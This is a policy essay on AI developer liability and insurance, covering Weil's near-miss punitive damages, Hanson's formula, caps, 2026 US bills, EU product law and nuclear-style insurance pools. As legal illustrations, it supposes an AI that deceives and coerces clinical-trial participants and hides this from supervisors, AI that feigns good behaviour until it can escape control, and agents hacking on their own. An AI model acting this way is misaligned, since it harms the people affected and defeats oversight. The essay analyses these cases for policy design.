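Prosecutors could convict Blankenship because detailed safety rules already existed for mines, but few such rules exist for AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and sets civil fines of up to $1 million per violation. An executive who lied to investors or regulators about a dangerous model could face fraud charges, but one who honestly misjudged the danger would probably not go to prison.

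### Founders' unsold shares

For most founders, the largest financial penalty would be the collapse in the value of their own shares, which could happen without a lawsuit. Each 1% of Anthropic was worth about $17.5 billion on the first day of trading. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, or around 0.1% of the company. Some had probably sold shares privately before then, but Anthropic's owners as a group still have a great deal to lose.

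A hypothetical founder with $17.5 billion in Anthropic stock and $500 million elsewhere would lose 97% of that fortune in a disaster that destroyed the company. This is a serious objection to the claim that founders are hedged. By contrast, New England's marriage laws shielded the household from a third of its loss in the typical example.

But a founder who lost 97% would still have $500 million. If each tenfold increase in wealth adds one unit of wellbeing, as in one of the earlier calculations, a fall from $18 billion to $500 million loses about 1.6 units, and a fall to $100,000 loses about 5.3. The outside money is under 3% of the founder's wealth, yet it prevents about 70% of the loss in wellbeing. A founder who cared only about this loss would accept more than three times the chance of disaster with the outside money than without it.

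The true figure is probably somewhere between these two. Founders may value their billions for status, control and what they could give away, as well as for comfort. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. For founders who mean to keep that promise, a crash would mostly destroy money they would have given away, and $500 million held elsewhere wouldn't replace it.

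Founders can also reduce their financial exposure without giving up power. Anthropic's co-founders jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. They could sell much of their ordinary stock and probably keep those votes. They don't have complete control, because a separate trust can choose a majority of the board.

Zuckerberg has nearly all of his fortune in Meta and controls most of its votes, so he has a great deal to lose if the company fails. Altman has less money at stake in OpenAI, which gave him no shares when it restructured in October 2025. His wealth comes mostly from other investments. If OpenAI collapsed, he would lose his job and much of his reputation but might keep most of his money, unless the same disaster ruined those investments too. Without shares, he also has less to gain financially from releasing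 a model early.

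## Proposals to change liability

If an AI-designed virus did $5 trillion of damage, the victims might recover only 6% of their losses, even if a court held Anthropic liable for all of it. Many people want to change the law so that AI developers have more to lose. Three questions help to compare their proposals. Would the person who decides whether to release a model bear the cost? Would the threat of liability still deter a company when the damage could exceed everything it owns? Would the proposal reduce the risk of extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue?

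### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed the most detailed plan for dealing with damage that no company could pay for. His plan, set out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), starts with strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and would have prevented their injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to make AI systems safe.

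Courts also judge negligence narrowly. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. So a developer could run all the standard tests, release a model whose safeguards its own engineers doubted, and probably owe nothing. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and Weil would apply the same rule to developers of advanced AI.

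Strict liability alone does little about disasters that cost more than a company can pay. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay in advance, through punitive damages (money on top of compensation) for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, and they receive $10 million in total compensation. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected damage from that risk was $2 billion (0.2% of $1 trillion), which is split among the participants, so each gets another $20 million.

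This example leaves out the chance that no such accident happens. A developer might release a dangerous system and never get caught by a small failure. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages, S, that can allow for this:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the average loss from disasters too big to compensate, which is $2 billion here. CP is the harm this victim suffered, and CT is all the compensable harm a reasonable person would have expected from the system at the time of release. The last fraction measures how closely this kind of accident is tied to the catastrophe, compared with the system's other accidents. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the small accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%.

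If the clinical trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, a tenth of the harm that occurred. The formula therefore multiplies the punitive damages by ten.

| Chance of the small accident | Total punitive damages | Compared with Anthropic's roughly $220 billion in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 1% |
| 10% | $20 billion | 9% |
| 1% | $200 billion | 91% |
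| 0.1% | $2 trillion | Nine times as much |

The developer's average payment is $2 billion in every row, as long as it can pay. Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has done, but then the developer would pay less on average than the risk is worth. A developer with a 10% chance of a small accident would pay $2 billion if the accident happened, or $200 million on average, for a risk worth $2 billion.

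So the plan depends on how often small failures come before big ones, as Weil acknowledges. If there are 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times larger than the biggest insurable loss, but with only ten warning accidents the limit falls to ten times. An AI system that behaves well until it can escape human control might give no warning.

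### What this does about extinction

Weil intends the plan to cover extinction, and gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. American regulators value a life at around $10 million, so eight billion lives would be worth $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash.

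Even if a warning accident were certain, $220 billion would cover an extinction risk of only about 1 in 360,000. A developer whose system carried a 1-in-10,000 risk and one whose system carried a 1-in-100 risk would both go bankrupt after the first warning accident. Both would try hard to prevent that accident, because bankruptcy is a severe penalty. But the second developer would gain nothing by reducing its extinction risk to 1 in 10,000, unless the same work also prevented the warning accident. Some AI researchers think the extinction risk from AI as a whole is 10% or more, although the risk from any single system is presumably lower.

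The plan has one advantage over ordinary liability when it comes to private hedges. The founder pays for the catastrophe without living through it, so how well they expect to survive doesn't matter, and a bunker can't protect them from a $2 billion judgment while the courts still work. Wealth outside the company still helps, though, because limited liability protects it.

The company would pay the punitive damages, so someone who owns 1% of it would lose only $20 million of the $2 billion. That person would also receive only 1% of the profit from an early release, so the damages could still change the decision of someone motivated by money. They would have less effect on a founder who owns no shares or mainly wants to be first.

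### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version of this idea in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. He reasoned that every such disaster should have many near misses, and suggested strict liability for them with damages of

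D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose the numbers M and F. N is the number of these eight conditions that helped cause the harm: the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property, or its owners monitored it negligently.

The amount a developer would owe depends heavily on F, and nobody knows how to choose it. If M is $10 million and F is 3, the developer would owe $20 million × 27, or $540 million, for the clinical trial, which involved an agent, deliberate deception and arguably poor monitoring. An accident that did the same harm but met all eight conditions would cost $131 billion. If lawmakers set F at 10 instead, the developer would owe $20 billion for the clinical trial alone.

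Hanson's formula spares the jury from estimating the chance of extinction. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan, Weil objects that the formula gives every condition equal weight and that many of the conditions aren't yes-or-no questions. He also doubts that it would limit juries' discretion as much as it seems to. But because of Hanson's M, a developer would owe large damages even for a failed escape that hurts hardly anyone, and such escapes may be the best warnings available.

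Hanson later added that much of the extra money should go to a broader recipient than the victims. This would also improve Weil's plan, because someone who can collect $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury has a reason to get injured.

### Trout's cap

Trout also proposes strict liability, but only for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a hospital that used the model. This would avoid long disputes about who was to blame. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

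A cap looks like a gift to developers. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what they pay, so a legal cap set well above their assets, with insurance behind it, would make them pay more than they do now. Without a cap, he expects premiums to be prohibitive. (Trout now works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the answer.)

In the founder model, a $200 billion cap on liability keeps most of the benefit of full liability for a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. If the founder treats the company's damages as their own, they accept a 1% chance of disaster with no liability, about 0.05% with the cap, and 0.01% with full liability. The cap works much less well for larger disasters, because the founder would still accept about 0.05% if the loss were $100 trillion.

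Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power, where Congress capped liability in 1957. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can require safety measures even if the owner isn't liable for the worst accidents, but nobody can write such rules for AI yet. A cap also makes more sense for compensating victims than for preventing catastrophes. Trout leaves the losses that no insurer could cover, including extinction, to other policies.

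A third way to deal with bankruptcy is to make rival developers pay the damages that the bankrupt firm cannot. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan in which each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. This gives every developer a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But five companies with $220 billion each could still pay only $1.1 trillion in total, and a pandemic that ruined one of them might ruin the others.

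### Could courts do it?

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the AI caused their injury. With a virus, they might have to trace it to a criminal, find the criminal's conversations with a chatbot, and show that the chatbot's advice made a difference. The evidence would be on the developer's computers, and getting it through a lawsuit is expensive. A law that made developers keep records and hand them over might help victims as much as strict liability would.

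Weil's proposal for punitive damages faces bigger legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. In the clinical trial example they are 200 times the compensation, so a limit of nine would reduce them from $2 billion to $90 million. Weil thinks that courts could change these doctrines but probably won't, and that legislation is more likely. California, where several leading developers are based, would also have to change its rule against insuring punitive damages before insurers could cover them.

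Another difficulty is that a jury has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil gives two good replies. Regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before a failure has provided evidence about the system. Juries also don't need to be accurate, as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low, because developers respond to the average penalty they expect.

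The second reply fails when a jury's high guess would bankrupt the company. Suppose the correct sum is $200 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $380 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $220 billion can't pay more than that, so its average payment is only $120 billion. The experts who testify at these trials would disagree by far more than this.

Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula is meant to discourage this by charging more for accidents that are closely tied to catastrophe, but it doesn't address concealment. If reporting a near miss could cost $2 billion, a company has a strong reason to settle quietly with anyone who noticed, so the plan would need severe penalties for hiding accidents.

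### Innovation and foreign rivals

Critics say that strict liability would slow useful inventions. Weil replies that it would stop a release only when the expected damage exceeds the expected benefit, which is when society should want it stopped. But a developer doesn't collect all the benefit. If an AI model cures a disease, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that paid for all the harm and kept a tenth of the benefit would hold back some systems that are worth having. To address this, Weil would subsidise useful research directly instead of excusing developers from paying for the damage.

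How much a liability law slows AI depends on the numbers in it. *Foom Liability*, a reply to Hanson's piece of the same name, at first treats his plan as close to a total ban. On reflection, it prefers the plan to a pause and suggests that the most ambitious developers carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

A harder objection to answer is that a developer could move abroad, or lose the race to a Chinese company that faces no such liability. Weil points out that foreign developers would still be liable if they harmed Americans, although American courts would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that one between the United States and China may not be feasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see Hanson's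 rules helping if they applied worldwide.

Even so, the objection is weaker than companies tend to claim. Much of the risky work in 2026 happens at a few American companies that are mainly competing with each other, and one American law would bind all of them. It would also most affect the developers with the most to lose in American courts, and those developers currently have the strongest models.

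### Washington in late 2026

Liability has become unusually popular in American politics, partly because it lets politicians be tough on AI companies without writing safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules would. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent accused AI companies of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield", and said the government wouldn't give them one.

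Existing law may not do what Bessent wants. The main American hacking law requires intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could go to prison for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Whether the developer or the business using the model would pay is also unsettled (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

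On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force ordered companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Liability gives companies a reason not to disclose, since doing so provides evidence to people who might sue them. The task force threatened consequences for staying silent but didn't say what they were.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus supports liability but argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) that it is not a reason to oppose regulation. He is right, at least for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company responsible.

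Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act in October. It would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want developers to be liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill includes criminal as well as civil liability, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
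- Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on the same day as Trahan's draft was reported. It relies more on federal testing, as described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Trahan's draft would close the gap in negligence law that Weil criticizes. But even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has, so strict liability alone would have little effect on the worst disasters. Prosecutors could use the Hawley–Murphy bill's criminal provisions against individual executives, but the bill covers only hacking. Democrats take control of Congress in January and are preparing more bills on testing and liability, though President Trump could veto them.

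Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), this threshold determines when the government can intervene, not who pays afterward, although news reports sometimes discuss it alongside liability.

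Blocking a release works even if the company has little money, and it could prevent extinction if officials recognised the danger in time. It would do less about a model the company was already using internally. Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it asked California to focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, and only where their precautions fell short of best practice. Weil pointed out at the time that nobody would be left to hold a company responsible for human extinction.

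Other proposals would give developers more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their AI, if the developers publish enough information about the AI. Federal laws that override state ones could also protect developers, though less obviously. In June 2026, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a later Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care.

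Most American injury law is state law, which a federal AI law could override. Weil wants any federal AI law to include a savings clause, a sentence stating that people can still sue. Without one, a judge might decide that Congress meant the new rules to replace lawsuits. A law passed to make AI safer would then give developers a legal hedge by protecting them from those lawsuits.

### Europe's new product law

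The European Union has gone further than the United States with ordinary strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

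The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. A developer can't reduce what it owes the victim because a criminal contributed to the harm, which could matter a lot in the virus example. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products at €70 million or more.

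Still, the law deals with compensation and doesn't provide for punitive damages or cover businesses' losses. A developer can usually avoid liability if science at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. The law also doesn't address disasters that bankrupt the manufacturer, and executives don't have to pay damages.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It included rules on disclosing evidence and a presumption that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

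### Making executives answer in person

All of these laws mainly make companies pay, while personal accountability rules apply first to the people in charge. British banks have been subject to some of the strictest such rules since 2016. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must name the executive responsible for each important part of its business. If something goes wrong there, regulators can fine or ban that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

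Some banking rules restrict private hedges directly. A bank can't pay an executive's fine or buy insurance that covers it. Bankers must also promise not to use personal hedges or insurance to undo the effect of deferring their bonuses. Similar rules for AI could make a named executive responsible for each release and forbid the company to indemnify them.

The regime can also penalize executives when no catastrophe has happened. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023, regulators fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. TSB survived, and regulators didn't have to estimate how much worse the failure could have been. A regulator could treat an AI executive who skipped a safety test in the same way, even if the model never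 hurt anyone. If the risk is extinction, only this kind of penalty can be imposed in time. But a fine of that size would not deter an AI founder, so regulators would have to rely mainly on bans from the industry.

The regime came in alongside many other reforms after the financial crisis, so its own effect is hard to separate from theirs. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm evaluated it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

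Studies of related rules give firmer results, and most of them found side effects. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) examined earlier British rules that made banks defer executives' pay. Afterward, banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis, but more of their chief executives left voluntarily. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that a 2013 Indian law increasing independent directors' personal liability drove them away, especially from companies with more legal and regulatory risk.

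If personal liability drives executives to leave an AI company, their departures could do harm, depending on who leaves. Those who think a catastrophe is likely would be the most reluctant to accept personal responsibility for it, so a rule meant to make executives careful might leave the least worried people in charge.

There is also evidence that personal liability can make people too cautious. In *Are the Monitors Over-monitored?*, Banerjee, Cole and Duflo studied government-owned banks in India, where officials investigate loan officers over loans that go bad. When investigators charged someone at a bank, its other officers became more reluctant to lend, and credit fell by a few per cent. Critics of the British regime complain about slow approvals and executives who collect paperwork to defend themselves. In 2025, the British government proposed to halve the burden of complying with the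 regime.

Excess caution is less of a worry for AI than for bank loans, because developers who ignore most of the loss a catastrophe would cause society start with far too little caution. It matters more what they become cautious about, since an executive who fears a regulator might keep better records of safety tests or might tell the safety team to stop putting its concerns in writing.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

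Another way to reach executives is to hold back some of their pay and keep it if things go wrong. In 2025, British regulators cut the time that the most senior bankers must wait for part of their bonuses from up to eight years to four. A clawback takes back money that the executive has already received.

*How Do Bonus Cap and Clawback Affect Risk and Effort Choice?*, a 2018 Bank of England paper by Harris and colleagues, tested such rules in a laboratory. Participants took less risk when they could lose their bonus after a bad result. The effect weakened when they had to hit a high target to earn any bonus. This is discouraging for AI, where being first to a more powerful model is much like a high target.

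Executives can also shift to behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but instead cut spending on things like research to reach their profit targets. An AI clawback triggered by reported accidents might likewise lead executives to report fewer of them.

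American stock exchanges have required clawbacks of executive bonuses since 2023, and companies can't insure or indemnify executives against them. But the clawbacks apply only when a company corrects its accounts, so an executive whose model helped to start a pandemic could keep every bonus if the accounts were accurate.

Bonuses are the wrong target for most AI founders, because their fortunes are in shares. Making them keep the shares longer would stop them from cashing out, but it would also give them more to gain from a successful gamble. The bank chiefs with the largest stakes did worse in 2008. Putting some of the founders' safe money at risk would make more sense.

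The hypothetical founder has $17.5 billion in company stock and $500 million elsewhere. As a condition of selling shares, a rule could require the founder to keep $400 million of the outside money in a locked account for ten years and forfeit it after a catastrophe or a serious near miss. If each tenfold drop in wealth lowers wellbeing by one unit, a disaster that wipes out the company would then lower the founder's wellbeing by 2.3 units instead of 1.6, and the founder would accept about 30% less risk.

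No government has tried this on AI developers. It would affect the person who makes the decisions, and the money would be available even if the company had none. By itself, it would do almost nothing to deter a founder from risking extinction, since the founder would be dead too, but a founder who survived a near miss would still feel the loss of the $400 million. It also wouldn't affect a founder who never sells, or one like Altman, whose money was already in other investments.

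## Proposals to require or pool insurance

Trout and several other writers want to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. This seems self-defeating, because insurance is itself a private hedge. It covers costs that developers would otherwise pay, so requiring it ought to make them less careful.

Insurance might not make AI developers take more risk, because an insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to charge careless customers more, inspect them or turn them away. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) weighs these efforts against the carelessness that insurance encourages, and either effect can be stronger.

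### How an insurer can increase care

One of the clearest successes involves petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak fuel into drinking water. Michigan once had a public fund that paid for cleanups but didn't charge more for riskier tanks. After it closed, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the switch reduced the frequency of costly leaks by more than 20%. But they compared insurance priced by risk with a public fund that didn't price risk, so the result doesn't show that insured owners took more care than they would have without insurance.

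Premiums like these work for tanks because an insurer can get a tank's age and material from a form, but no such form exists for an AI model. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against hacking, expect insurers to price AI cover by crude facts such as the developer's size and its customers' industries. A developer could then lower its premium by selling less, but not by testing more. Trout replies that such premiums would still help, because competition probably makes developers release too much too quickly.

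Insurers can learn things from inspections that an application form leaves out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the insurer was monitoring them. Inspecting an AI developer is much harder, since most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Competition also discourages insurers from inspecting, because if one pays to develop a better safety test, its rivals can copy the test and undercut its prices.

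An insurer that can't measure risk precisely can still make cover conditional on known precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use more than a password to log in. This works badly when nobody knows which precautions matter. Insurers also pay for successful claims rather than for harm, so defeating claims can be a cheaper way for them to save money than preventing harm. After a hack, some insurers send the customer to lawyers who try to keep the investigation confidential, sometimes by discouraging a written report. This secrecy may help the customer win a lawsuit, but it makes later hacks harder to prevent.

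A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer still pays, so it gives the customer a reason to prevent losses. A $50 million deductible could make a start-up more careful, but it would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's cash. Deductibles can also fail when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because the customer may have gone out of business by then.

### The nuclear precedent

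Many proposals for AI borrow from the way the US insured nuclear power. In the 1950s, electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance with $500 million from the government, and limited liability to the total. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

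The owner of a large nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of liability cover for the site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on this cover. The pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect the plants and can add a surcharge to the premium. The surcharges tend to match the government regulator's findings, so the engineers can apparently tell a safer plant from a riskier one.

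If an accident costs more than $500 million, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions and the first $500 million come to about $16 billion. A company with 20 reactors and a perfect safety record could owe more than $3 billion for another company's mistake, so it has good reason to worry about badly run plants.

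But the company that caused the accident owes no more of the levy per reactor than other owners do. The levy therefore adds little to its reasons for care, though losing its plant is a severe penalty. The levy's effect on owners is also hard to judge because they have never had to pay it, even after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which cost the liability insurers only about $71 million.

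Inspections by the industry itself make up for some of this weakness. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons between them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout describes a case in which managers ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Executives whose savings are safe can still be penalized in this way, even if no accident has happened.

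The owners don't automatically owe anything above the cap, although Congress has promised to find the money and could charge the industry again. The costs above the cap could be large. In 2023, the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 23.4 trillion yen, or about $160 billion, including the cost of dismantling the plant.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any loss above it. Economists disagree about the subsidy's size. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimate depends heavily on the chance of a huge accident. If the uncovered loss averages $100 billion, the cap is worth $10 million a year when the annual chance is 1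 in 10,000, but only $100,000 when it is 1 in a million. Estimates for AI could easily differ by more than this factor of 100.

Nuclear insurers may have estimated the risk of reactor accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that a 1992 review of accident data supported the insurers' estimate. The longer record fits the government's figure better. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, and the insurers' rate would imply about ten. Plants became safer after 1979, so the insurers could have been right at the time. Premiums also include a markup, which inflates the risk inferred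 from them.

The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the nuclear record doesn't show how many accidents insurers and competitors prevented. It does show that they can inspect a dangerous industry competently.

### When insurance could help with AI

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who can't punish a company the way customers punish it for selling them faulty products. It also argues that insurance could address two problems in AI. Developers do too little safety research because competitors can use the results for free, and no single developer has enough reason to protect the industry's reputation, which one company's disaster could ruin. An insurer that covered all developers could pay for the research and enforce common standards.

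The paper also predicts that founders will be overconfident. Insurance has an advantage over liability here, because a founder who thinks a disaster is unlikely will disregard the threat of a future lawsuit but still has to pay this year's premium.

In the founder model's earlier example, a founder with no hedge who underestimated the danger tenfold left a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose that founder owns the whole company. Making the company liable for $2 billion of other people's losses lowers the chance to 8.3%. Requiring it to insure the same $2 billion, at a premium based on the true danger, lowers the chance to 3.3%. If the founder instead estimates the danger accurately, liability and insurance each lower the chance from 1% to 0.83%.

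That calculation assumes the insurer knows the true danger and can see every precaution. If the insurer shares the founder's optimism, requiring insurance discourages risk no more than ordinary liability does.

The paper also warns against designing the law so that many companies must buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accident. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of small risks and exclude the catastrophic ones. Large developers would use their own captive insurers, which have little reason to challenge them.

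The paper instead proposes requiring insurance only from the few most advanced developers, and only against named catastrophes. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and insurers owned by the developers themselves wouldn't count. Studies of pollution give some support to this focus on catastrophes. Insurance against small, frequent spills is sometimes associated with more pollution, while insurance against catastrophic spills seems to reduce it.

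Few insurers would want this business. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, and doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million in coverage. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, it would require insurance companies to form a pool like the one nuclear insurers formed.

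At a premium of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic's market value changes by $175 million when its share price moves by 0.01%, so even halving the premium for excellent safety work would give it little reason to delay a release. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more. If developers couldn't legally operate without a policy, an insurer could stop one from operating by refusing to cover it, so compulsory insurance would work much like a licence issued by a private company.

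### The proposals of 2026

In September, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposed a mutual owned by the leading AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by the same three authors, points to a model in the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

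A mutual needs strong inspections because sharing losses gives each member less reason to be careful. If five developers split every loss equally, each pays only 20% of the damage it causes. The students in Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment spent less on prevention when they split their losses, but unlike members of a mutual, they couldn't inspect or expel one another. Inspections would require developers to show their safety problems to competitors, and the members might all prefer a lenient standard to an expensive one.

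The first of Allen's four proposed measures is a shared database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices. Pilots already report near misses to a similar system, which removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment. Companies would report most AI incidents voluntarily, but a new law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Allen would also stop people from obtaining the reports for use in lawsuits. This would encourage honesty but make it harder to charge developers for near misses, as Weil wants to do.

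He also proposes a working group of federal and state officials on the AI exclusions that insurers are adding to ordinary policies. The group would require insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.

Allen's federal backstop for catastrophic losses follows the nuclear model. A July report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, suggested that private insurance pay roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry fund pay the next tens of billions, with the government paying only after that. Putting the government last keeps developers' money at stake. If Anthropic and four other developers each supplied a fifth of a $20 billion fund, a disaster at any of them could cost Anthropic $4 billion, or about 2% of its cash.

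Allen's last measure is to license independent organizations that check AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut will license up to five in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go further and give developers that pass a new legal hedge. It would presume that they aren't liable for harm of a kind that such an organization had checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence that the developer had acted badly on purpose, misled the checkers or hidden a danger.

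Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents his alternative, compulsory liability insurance. Car insurers fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because the insurers pay when a customer's car hits one. Allen replies that the checkers would need a public licence and couldn't own shares in the companies they check. These rules would remove one conflict of interest, but a developer could still pick the most lenient of five licensed organizations.

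In August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed making insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism. Each year it describes an attack in detail, and all but the smallest relevant insurers must estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud computing company. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

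Naming a danger in advance seems to help insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19. Companies that insured businesses against closure lost heavily, partly because courts ruled that their policies covered a risk the insurers thought they had excluded.

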